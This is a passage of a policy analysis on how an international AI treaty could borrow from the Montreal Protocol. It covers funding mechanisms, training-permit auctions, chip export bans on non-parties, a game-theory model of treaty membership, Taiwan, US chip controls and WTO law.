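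The fund should also subtract foreign owners' shares. TEAP takes 15% off its manufacturing estimates to account for foreign ownership. The right deduction for AI could be much larger, because American companies own many of the data centres in developing countries and can afford their own monitoring equipment.

A fund may have to pay a company to switch technologies more than once. According to a paper that the Ozone Secretariat prepared for the 2025 meeting, companies that had already switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs can receive money to switch again. An AI fund would face repeat costs more often, because data centres replace their chips about every five years and new chips may need new monitoring equipment.

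### Proposals for an AI fund

The UN's plan is to widen access to AI. In 2024 the advisory body that recommended the UN's scientific panel on AI also recommended a global fund for shared computing, datasets and training in countries that lack them. At India's AI summit in February 2026, António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Contributions would be voluntary, whereas Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol assigns each developed country a share of the contributions. A separate partnership called Current AI started at the Paris summit in 2025 with $400 million in commitments from governments, companies and foundations, and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years. It promotes AI in the public interest and doesn't ask countries to accept limits.

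Such money may well be useful, but it can't do what the Multilateral Fund did for China, because there is no treaty that countries could be rewarded for joining. Developing countries might also object if donors later made the money conditional on accepting a training cap. Negotiators who want to use AI access as an incentive should probably keep it separate from ordinary development aid from the start.

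Claire Dennis and colleagues set out the wider choices in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). Rich countries could share the resources for building AI, such as chips and data, give others access to finished systems, or share the financial proceeds. Their aim could be to support development, help countries make their own technological choices, or win partners for international agreements. These aims favor different designs. A country that wants independence will prefer its own chips to a subscription that a foreign company can cancel, while a donor worried about dangerous models will prefer the subscription.

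*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or obtain advanced AI and distribute it to underserved countries. Its precedents for the partnership are the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the international nuclear fuel bank. The paper cites an ozone panel as a model for a scientific commission, not for this partnership. It also argues that access to AI could encourage countries to join an agreement, though it calls this argument speculative. That incentive would still resemble the one the Multilateral Fund provides under the ozone treaties.

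Ho and colleagues also question how much access to AI would help where people lack training, infrastructure and local AI businesses. A hospital with unreliable electricity, for example, may gain more from a generator than from a better AI model. Refrigerator factories faced fewer of these obstacles because they already had customers and workers who knew the product.

For revenue sharing, the best-known design is *The Windfall Clause* (2020) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. In one illustration, it gives away 1% of whatever it earns between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and larger shares above that. World output is about $110 trillion, so the first threshold is $110 billion a year. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe

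0.01 × ($200 billion − $110 billion) = $0.9 billion.

That annual sum is nearly as much as the ozone fund's record three-year budget. But most AI developers are a long way from such profits, and a government deciding in 2027 whether to sign a treaty will give little weight to a promise that may never pay anything. A training cap would also make such profits less likely.

### Selling permits for training

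In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph suggests another source of money. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need tradable permits for their share. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. If the regulator auctions the permits, the revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

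Christoph gives no prices, so the figures here are illustrative. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 55 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation, which would cost about $110 million at $2 an hour. If permits cost a tenth of that, or $11 million, a developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 would pay $8.8 million and one with a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $16.5 million. The $7.7 million difference might persuade a company to pay for a serious evaluation, though it is small compared with the budget of a leading laboratory. At this price, regulators could raise $965 million over three years if developers spent about $10 billion on permitted training, which the largest ones probably already do.

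This scheme is modeled on the European Union's carbon market, not the ozone treaties. Christoph accepts that it would have difficulties, since compute isn't the same as harm and developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs. A more basic problem is that it conflicts with a strict treaty. If the parties ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues want, regulators will have no large runs to sell permits for. A looser cap would raise revenue, but it would also give the countries that received the money a reason to vote for more training.

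A small fee on chips would avoid part of this problem, because data centres would keep buying them to run existing models. Nvidia sold nearly $200 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2026. A 0.1% fee on those sales would raise almost $200 million a year, enough to fund the regulatory offices in the estimate above. The fee could be collected from a few manufacturers, using the same records as the chip register. It would still need the consent of the United States, whose companies would pay most of it.

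### What a billion dollars would buy

The same sums would be small for a fund that paid for computing power. At about $31,000 per chip, $965 million would buy about 31,000 H100s, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The table compares this amount with other budgets.

| Money or site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Ozone fund, 2027–2029 ($695 million) | 22,000 |
| Ozone fund, 2024–2026 ($965 million) | 31,000 |
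| Guterres's target for an AI fund ($3 billion) | 96,000 |
| G42's approved purchase for the UAE | 100,000 |
| OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at its planned size | About 1 million |

The ozone fund's entire record budget would therefore buy enough chips for about 3% of the capacity planned for one data centre. If the fund divided them equally among 144 countries, each would get around 214. That many chips could transform a university's research, but they wouldn't persuade the UAE to give up anything.

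Pooling the chips in a few regional centres would be better, because smaller countries could share engineers and electricity contracts, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. It would also be safer. Even 214 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half months, so an access programme that handed out chips without monitoring would undermine the treaty.

### Paying for what would have happened anyway

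Incremental cost depends on a guess about what a country would do without the treaty, and the ozone parties have sometimes guessed badly. For most Article 5 countries, the baseline for cutting HFCs is their average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their older baseline for HCFCs. The added 65% allows for factories that would switch from HCFCs to HFCs. But EIA calculates that by 2020–2022 these countries had on average only 41% of their HCFC consumption left, so the allowance was too generous.

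Ethiopia's plan shows the effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Ethiopia's HFCs | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Average consumption, 2020–2022 | 229,385 |
| Consumption, 2024 | 199,749 |
| Official baseline | 347,035 |
| Proposed limit for 2029 | 312,332 |

The plan would cut consumption by 10% from the baseline while allowing it to rise by 56% from 2024. Of the first 73 national plans that the committee approved, 61 similarly allow more consumption in 2029 than the country averaged in 2020–2022. EIA, which campaigns for faster cuts, accepts that some growth was expected. The money may also do some good by training technicians and improving import controls, but the plan does not guarantee donors a 10% cut from 2024 consumption.

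An AI fund that paid for restraint would do much worse, because most countries have no prospect of training a frontier model. They could promise not to train one, take the money and change nothing. Paying for a regulator or an inspection avoids this problem, since the donor gets something that didn't exist before.

### Rewarding threats to build

The clearest warning comes from the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which the ozone parties didn't run. It let developed countries meet part of their emission targets by buying credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that counted as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide under the protocol. A factory that burned its HFC-23 earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

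A typical factory could produce about 30 kg of HFC-23 for every tonne of HCFC-22. Burning it earned

0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits,

worth about €3,500 at €10 each. The burning itself cost less than €100. Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. Buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for cuts that would have cost less than €100 million if governments had simply paid for the equipment.

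The mechanism's rules excluded new factories and limited credits to past production levels, because its designers foresaw that people might build factories just to earn credits. Existing factories still had a reason to make more of the waste gas. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some produced less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it and more when they could. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

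The Multilateral Fund now supports HFC-23 projects too, but it pays agreed incremental costs instead of a market price for the damage avoided. This removes most of the profit from creating the problem. But the Ozone Secretariat notes that the November 2026 meeting asked scientists for more analysis of why countries still report less HFC-23 than observers detect in the atmosphere.

An AI fund that paid $100 million for each cancelled data centre would encourage the same behaviour, because a plan costs even less to produce than a waste gas. A government would need only a site, an architect's drawings and a provisional order for chips. Some governments might build the first half of a data centre and then ask for money to stop. The fund should therefore never pay for cancelled projects. If it has to compensate owners for existing chips, it should cover only those inventoried before negotiations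 began and pay no more than the cost of moving or converting them.

### When donors pay less

The $695 million for 2027–2029 is well below the bottom of TEAP's range, and many delegates thought it didn't reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). At the July talks, though, Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and other donors wanted estimates based on actual consumption rather than the maximum the rules allow. The large sum left over supports the donors' case, but EIA concludes from it that the committee should have financed more ambitious projects. Either way, the fund would have had more trouble if the countries had been ready to spend that money.

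Other funds are under more pressure. Eckstein writes in *Multilateral climate funds* (2026) that major donors are cutting climate finance, and that Germany missed its €6 billion commitment for 2025. An AI fund would compete for the same budgets. It would be more vulnerable to cuts than the ozone fund, because a chip register needs staff every year, while a factory only has to be converted once. If payments stopped, a poor country might have to close its AI regulator within months.

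A treaty could require the fund to keep two years of salaries in reserve, or use the chip fee to pay them. The parties would also need to decide how to divide any remaining bill. The current UN scale assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China. China has no obligation to pay into the ozone fund because it is an Article 5 country, but it would struggle to claim the same status for AI. Dividing the bill by national chip capacity would be simpler, and the United States would pay more than half. That is probably fairer, but less likely to pass the Senate.

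### Access that spreads dangerous abilities

Access to advanced AI can help people do what a treaty is supposed to prevent, whereas giving a country a safer refrigerant doesn't help it make CFCs. For example, a model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Ho and colleagues warn that this problem could stop their Collaborative from distributing useful systems widely.

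Recipients can remove a model's safeguards if the fund gives them its weights. The fund could instead keep the weights on monitored servers and let hospitals use the model over the internet, which would allow it to block suspicious requests and close accounts. The servers would also need limits on bulk use to prevent distillation. Many countries could start with specialised models, such as ones that read X-rays or predict crop diseases, which are useful and much less dangerous.

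Governments may not want to depend on servers that a foreign company or its government can switch off. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a better guide to this problem than the Multilateral Fund. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country that can't buy fuel elsewhere can apply for it under published conditions, which include nuclear inspections. This gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. An international body could similarly host AI models and cut off a country only for breaches listed in the treaty. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model may fall behind commercial ones within months, so AI companies would have to keep supplying new versions.

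## Restricting trade in compute with countries that stay outside

Money and access to AI make joining a treaty more attractive. The ozone negotiators also penalized staying out, by requiring parties to restrict trade with countries that hadn't joined. An AI treaty could do the same with chips, since even fewer companies make advanced chips than made CFCs. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 without a treaty, which gives drafters some evidence of how well such restrictions work.

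### What Article 4 bans

The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. The rule on exports was weaker. Only Article 5 countries had to stop exporting to non-parties, starting in 1993. Developed countries could continue, but from the same date UNEP's text of Article 3 no longer let them subtract these exports when they calculated their consumption.

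In 1992 a developed country with a consumption limit of 80 ODP-tonnes could make 100 tonnes, sell 20 to a non-party and stay within the limit. In 1993 the same trade would put its consumption at 100. It would have to cut production to 80, and each tonne it sold to the non-party would leave one less for its own customers. The parties decided in 1990 that this wasn't strict enough and agreed to ban all exports to non-parties from 1993.

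The current version, UNEP's *Article 4*, also covers products that contain the chemicals. In Nairobi in June 1991, the parties adopted a list that includes refrigerators, car air conditioners, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards, but exempts items in travellers' luggage. For a country with an export industry, this list was probably more threatening than the ban on the chemicals, because a refrigerator factory outside the protocol could lose its foreign customers even if it had plenty of CFCs.

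Negotiators also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. After advice from the technology panel, the parties concluded in November 1993 that a ban was "not feasible", according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*. They asked the panel to keep reviewing the question but never introduced a ban.

Article 4's mildest restrictions are on technology. Parties must discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies, loans or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Equipment for recycling or replacing the chemicals is exempt because it helps the ozone layer wherever it is used.

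The trade bans apply to any state that hasn't accepted the limits on a given chemical, so a country can be a party for some chemicals and a non-party for others. According to a summary by the British government's Global Atmosphere Division, after the 1992 meeting, parties that hadn't ratified the London Amendment or sent in the required data by May 1993 would count as non-parties for the chemicals the amendment had added. This gave governments a reason to ratify each amendment as well as the original treaty. For HFCs, the bans don't start until 2033.

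### Outsiders who comply, and the condition for starting

Article 4 has an exception for a non-party that follows the rules anyway. If a meeting of the parties finds that the country fully complies with the limits and trade bans, and the country has sent in its data, parties may trade with it as if it had joined. In 1992 UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* applied this exception to Colombia, which complied although its membership hadn't yet taken effect. The ban therefore depends on what a country does about the chemicals, so a compliant country doesn't lose trade because its ratification procedures are slow.

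The trade bans would have been a weak threat if only a few small countries had applied them. UNEP's *Article 16* therefore allowed the protocol to enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The United States used roughly 310,000 of the world's 1.05 million tonnes of CFCs that year, or 30%. Without it, nearly all the other countries would have had to join to reach two-thirds. By the deadline, ratifying countries represented more than 80% of consumption.

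Negotiators would need to think more carefully about what a similar rule for AI should measure. The United States has over half of the world's AI computing power, so a rule requiring ratification by countries that hold two-thirds of it would need the United States but perhaps not China. Negotiators who consider China essential should name it in the treaty as a country that must ratify. They might also require the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment to join first, because an export ban can't work without them.

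### How trade bans change the decision to join

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that the trade bans changed the problem governments faced. Normally each country does best if it does nothing while the others protect the ozone layer. The bans make it best for a country to do what most others do, so governments mainly need to be confident that enough of them will join.

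Suppose ten identical countries can each join an agreement. A country that joins pays 5 to comply, and its efforts give every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten join, each gets 10 − 5 = 5. But whatever the others do, a country that joins pays 5 for an extra benefit of 1. Each country is therefore better off by 4 if it stays out, so none joins.

Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each severed trade link costs *t* to the countries at both ends. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, staying out costs *kt* in lost trade. Joining also has a trade cost, (9 − *k*)*t*, because the new member has to cut its links with the remaining outsiders. The country therefore joins if

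4 + (9 − *k*)*t* < *kt*, or *k* > 2/*t* + 4.5.

At *t* = 1 the threshold is 6.5, so a country joins once seven others have.

| Others that have joined | Result of staying out | Result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −13 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 |

Two outcomes are stable, one in which no country joins and one in which all do. Every government may wait for seven others to join first, and an entry-into-force condition solves this. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified, the early ones lose nothing until then, the eighth gains 1 by ratifying, and the last two follow because staying out is worse. Without trade bans, the same condition would leave two countries outside permanently, each with a benefit of 8 while each member got 3.

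The result depends heavily on *t*, the value of each trade link. At *t* = 0.5, a country joins only if all nine others have, and below about 0.44 it won't join even then. A country that learns to make its own chips lowers its *t*, because it loses less when the others stop selling to it. However large *t* is, at least five others must join first in this example, because joining a smaller group would cut the country off from the larger group outside.

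Real chip trade is much less equal than this, which makes it easier to persuade countries that depend on one supplier. If a country would lose 6 without that supplier's chips and trades little with other outsiders, it will join as soon as the supplier does, because it would lose only 4 by joining. Most of the world depends on American chip designers and Taiwanese factories in roughly this way. But the threat of being cut off gives the supplier itself no reason to join, and the United States is the government that most needs persuading.

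Barrett also considers whether members would really carry out the threat to restrict trade, since doing so hurts them too. Members had good reason to restrict trade in CFCs, because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the protocol. AI developers could similarly move their training runs to countries outside an AI agreement, so members that cared about the cap would want to stop them. Chip companies would still lobby for exceptions whenever a large customer was in one of those countries.

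Early members also face a cost that the example leaves out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, points out that somebody must monitor the countries that stay outside. Monitoring costs most at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the bill, so small countries may hesitate to join. The team wants the United States, China and other large economies to cover this cost in the early years.

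### What an AI treaty could cut off

Each part of Article 4 has a rough counterpart for AI, but two of the most important AI exports have no ozone equivalent.

| Ozone trade | AI trade | Could a party enforce a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| The chemicals | AI chips | Mostly, with some smuggling |
| Technology for making them | Chipmaking equipment | Yes, for the largest machines |
| Products containing them | Servers and robots with AI chips inside | Mostly |
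| None | Renting chips over the internet | Yes, if the data centre knows its customer |
| None | Access to models | Yes for models on company servers, no for open-weight models |
| Products made with them | Goods and software made with AI | Hardly ever |

For chips, a ban on exports to countries outside the treaty would have most of the effect, because few of those countries would have any chips to sell. A ban on imports from them would matter mainly if China stayed out and Huawei wanted foreign customers.

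An AI treaty should be strictest about chipmaking equipment, where Article 4 is mildest. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine can produce chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves. For sales between parties, their draft therefore presumes approval for chips but requires the Executive Council's unanimous consent for the equipment to make them.

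Renting is harder to judge, because a company in a non-party can use chips in a party's data centre without importing anything. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips this way in Malaysia and elsewhere. The draft from Scher and colleagues leaves such rentals legal, because inspectors would be monitoring the chips anyway, though it notes that parties could ban rentals later. Leaving them legal seems right, because an outsider that rents monitored chips can't secretly train a prohibited model on them, and it would lose access to them if the parties banned rentals.

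Suppliers can also withdraw access to a model much faster than they can recover a chip. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Treaty members could use the same power against countries that stay outside, but the episode gives foreign customers a reason to want models that the US government can't withdraw.

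Goods made with AI raise the problem that the ozone parties could not solve. A company in a non-party might use a banned model to write part of an accounting program or design a car door, and customs officers would find no trace of the model in either product. AI has probably contributed something to most traded products. A treaty could instead restrict products that let customers directly use a non-party's model, such as a chatbot or a robot that runs on one. These are closer to a refrigerator that contains CFCs, and an inspector can at least ask which model they use.

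### Proposals for refusing chips to outsiders

The main proposals to restrict compute trade with outside countries base their trade rules on nuclear, aviation and financial agreements, not on Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without international safeguards. An international AI agency would write the safeguards for frontier AI and check whether countries followed them. Parties would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that didn't. A country that later complied could ask the parties to reassess it.

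Belfield would introduce this in four phases. First, each advanced chip would get an identity number and an entry in a register, which could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Auditors would then trace who was responsible for each chip and make random checks. Next, manufacturers would build in security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location or disable it remotely. In the fourth phase, the parties would begin withholding chips from countries that ignored the safeguards.

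The scheme affects only about one in 400,000 chips traded. Belfield also thinks outsiders couldn't prepare by stockpiling, because chips go out of date so quickly. This is true for a company that wants to keep up with a moving frontier. But a training cap would stop the parties' own models from getting bigger, so an outsider's old chips could be enough to overtake them. If India stayed out, it could use its roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents to do about 800 training runs a year, each of 10²⁴ FLOP, without importing another chip.

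*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a new international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. To qualify, a country would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 chips. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. A small country without its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies directly.

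The proposal to restrict trade in compute is modelled on civil aviation. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short of the agency's standards. Another precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented.

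To get certified, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law. Governments are usually reluctant to punish an outsider because each would prefer that others bore the cost, but this rule would make punishment the default, so a government would have to act to avoid it. Article 4 similarly obliges parties to impose the bans. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's departure could start a cascade. In the ten-country example at *t* = 1, three departures would be enough, because each of the seven remaining members would then do better by leaving too.

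Scher and colleagues propose the broadest restrictions. Under their chip article, members would presumptively deny any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party. They would also need permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which would include the processors in practically every modern phone and laptop. This would make *t* very large. Few governments could accept losing their supply of ordinary electronics for long. But members would lose those sales too, and would struggle to justify restricting chips for washing machines as a way to prevent superintelligence, so a narrower ban would be easier to keep up for years.

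### Taiwan

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan can't join most treaties because China claims it as part of its territory. If an AI treaty treated Taiwan like any other non-party, ASML couldn't sell chipmaking equipment to TSMC, and the parties would cut off most of their supply of advanced chips.

The ozone parties had a smaller version of this problem with Taiwan. *Montreal Protocol: Taiwan*, a British government memo from June 1993, recorded that officials had asked the European Commission and other member states to agree that Article 4 didn't subject Taiwan to trade controls. They also wanted European law to replace "non-parties" with the protocol's own phrase, "any State not party", presumably because a government that doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state can't treat it as a state outside the protocol. In a note of the same month, also headed *Montreal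 Protocol: Taiwan*, a legal adviser found that the new draft used the preferred wording in most places but kept "non-Party" in one article. European ozone law later gained a separate article for territories that the protocol didn't cover. Taiwan chose to follow the protocol's limits.

Scher and colleagues instead suggest inspecting chip factories under an arrangement similar to the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

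This would be harder to arrange for chips, because Taiwan's chip factories would be the most important sites covered by the AI treaty, whereas its nuclear industry was never essential to China. China would want to inspect the factories itself, and Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome inspectors who answered to Beijing. Everyone might accept inspectors from an international body, with American officials present and cameras that both governments had tested. China could also check many of the chips on arrival, since each one leaves Taiwan for a known buyer.

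A treaty could also make room for Taiwan by referring to "jurisdictions" or "customs territories" instead of states. Taiwan has belonged to the World Trade Organization since 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and China joined a few weeks earlier. An entry-into-force condition based on chip production would need careful wording too, because it could never be met if only states could ratify and Taiwan's factories counted towards the total.

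### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. A rule of October 2023 covered such chips too by restricting them based on processing performance, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20.

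Washington then changed the limits repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25%. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Restrictions had tightened again by the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen. A ban puts pressure on a government only if that government expects it to last, and these reversals gave Beijing little reason to expect that. Chinese regulators had also discouraged companies from buying the H20 while sales were allowed.

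Before that, the Biden administration had tried to extend the controls to the whole world. Its rule of January 2025 let the United States and 18 allies buy freely, barred China and some other countries, and gave most of the rest a national allocation for 2025–2027. The standard allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance, or

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100-equivalents.

Washington later let G42 in the UAE buy twice that many. A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security. The middle group included Poland, Switzerland and Israel, whose governments were surprised to be in it. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows whether the allocations would have persuaded any government to sign.

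The controls seem to have limited China's computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. China's *t* is therefore lower than it was in 2022 but still well above zero. It may keep falling. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though it hadn't yet produced working chips.

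Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. When China announced broad controls on rare earth exports in October 2025, manufacturers around the world faced shortages. Within weeks, the US and China agreed to suspend several of their newest restrictions for a year. An AI treaty that left China outside would have to withstand the same kind of retaliation.

### Smuggled chips and downloaded models

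Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments had found relatively little chip smuggling, but later estimates are higher. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) reports that Huawei also obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through intermediary companies. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in Senate testimony that smugglers were probably obtaining computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

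How much this smuggling matters depends on the aim. If the United States only wants to stay ahead, 140,000 smuggled chips are a nuisance, because its own companies have millions. But they would be disastrous for a treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, because 140,000 H100s running at 50% utilisation could perform over 2,000 prohibited runs a year. A treaty would also have some advantages over the American controls. If China were a party, its police would look for smuggled chips instead of ignoring them, and a chip register would show which buyer had let them go.

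A developer who publishes a model's weights in effect exports them to every country, including those outside the treaty. The American rule of 2025, since withdrawn, restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights but exempted open-weight models, because published weights can no longer be controlled. The best open-weight models now come from China. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

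An outsider that lost access to American models tomorrow would be set back by a few months, as long as it had enough chips to run models with published weights instead. Parties could forbid their developers to publish the weights of new models above some level of capability. That would preserve the value of access to later models, but outsiders could still use those already published. Threatening to withhold chips therefore gives countries a much stronger reason to join than threatening to withhold models, and it works best on countries that have few chips and no way to make them.

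### Denial without a way to join

Under Article 4, a country could end the ban on trade with it by joining the protocol or by complying without joining. South Korea first expanded its CFC production, then joined in 1992 when it faced losing its export markets, as Duncan Brack describes in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996). China couldn't end the American chip controls by limiting training runs or admitting inspectors, because the United States wasn't asking for either.

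A ban that offers no way to join can slow a country down, but it can't bring that country into an agreement. In Barrett's model, the threat works because countries are worse off outside the treaty than inside it. If a country can't join, its sensible response is to reduce the harm the ban does. China put about $47 billion into a new state fund for its chip industry in 2024. It had been pursuing self-sufficiency since well before 2022, so the export controls aren't the only cause, but they made that policy much easier to justify. Each year a ban continues without an offer to join probably reduces the pressure a later treaty could apply.

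In the UAE, by contrast, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies, and Washington later approved its large chip purchases. The conditions had little to do with AI safety, but they show that a government with no chip industry will accept demands in return for supply. Belfield defends the Secure Chips Agreement on related grounds, arguing that the present controls exclude China whatever it does, whereas the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

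An AI version of the ozone rule might read:

> Parties shall not export AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a jurisdiction outside this agreement, unless the technical body finds that the jurisdiction observes the training cap, registers its chips and admits inspectors. The technical body shall decide within 90 days of receiving an application. The Executive Council may overturn that decision only by consensus.

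The last sentence matters because the draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each a veto. If the council had to approve every exception, China could block one for Taiwan and the United States could block one for Iran, even if Taiwan's and Iran's chips were fully open to inspection. A government blocked this way would have no more reason to comply than China has now.

Negotiators may worry that countries would use the exception for compliant outsiders to avoid paying their share of the treaty's costs. This caused little trouble under the ozone treaties, because joining gave countries a vote and gave poor countries access to money from the fund. An AI treaty could also reserve votes and funding for members, and charge compliant outsiders for their inspections.

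### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid bans on imports and exports, and require governments to treat all WTO members equally. A treaty that restricted trade with non-parties would break both principles unless an exception applied. Nobody has challenged Article 4 on these grounds, and a challenger would now be hard to find because nearly every country is a party to the ozone treaties. An AI treaty with a dozen members would leave out many countries that could challenge it.

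Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. Ozone negotiators could also rely on its exception for conserving natural resources, which doesn't help with AI. Trager and colleagues list what a WTO panel would weigh:

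- how important the protected interest is
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
- how severely it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

They think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass, provided the controls work. A ban on advanced AI chips has a good chance of passing, but the ban on 28-nanometre chips would be much harder to defend, because parties could restrict AI chips instead.

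The exception for compliant outsiders would also help here. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted an American ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles, after the United States changed it to admit shrimp from countries with comparably effective measures of their own. Two countries with the same AI safeguards are arguably in the same situation, even if only one has signed the treaty. A ban that treated them differently would look more like punishment for not signing than protection against dangerous AI.

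GATT Article XXI is broader. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government judges this for itself. WTO panels rejected that view in 2019 and 2022 and examined whether an emergency existed. China brought a case against the American chip controls in December 2022, but the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop the United States from restricting chip exports. It may matter more to the Netherlands or South Korea, whose companies would lose sales and whose governments rely on trade rules when larger countries put pressure on them.

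Article XXI also protects measures a government takes under its UN Charter obligations to keep the peace. If the United States and China founded an AI treaty together, they could ask the Security Council to make the chip ban binding on every country, which would settle most of the legal argument. If China stayed outside the treaty, it could veto such a resolution.

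## Granting exemptions for essential, military and research uses

Governments are more willing to join a treaty if they can ask for exceptions later. Parties to the ozone treaties have let drug companies, laboratories, farmers and quarantine officers keep using banned chemicals, under conditions that differ widely between these groups. Hospitals and safety researchers would make similar requests under an AI treaty. The treaty would also have to address military uses. Armed forces have no exemption of their own under the Montreal Protocol and have relied mostly on chemicals they already had.

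### The test for an essential use

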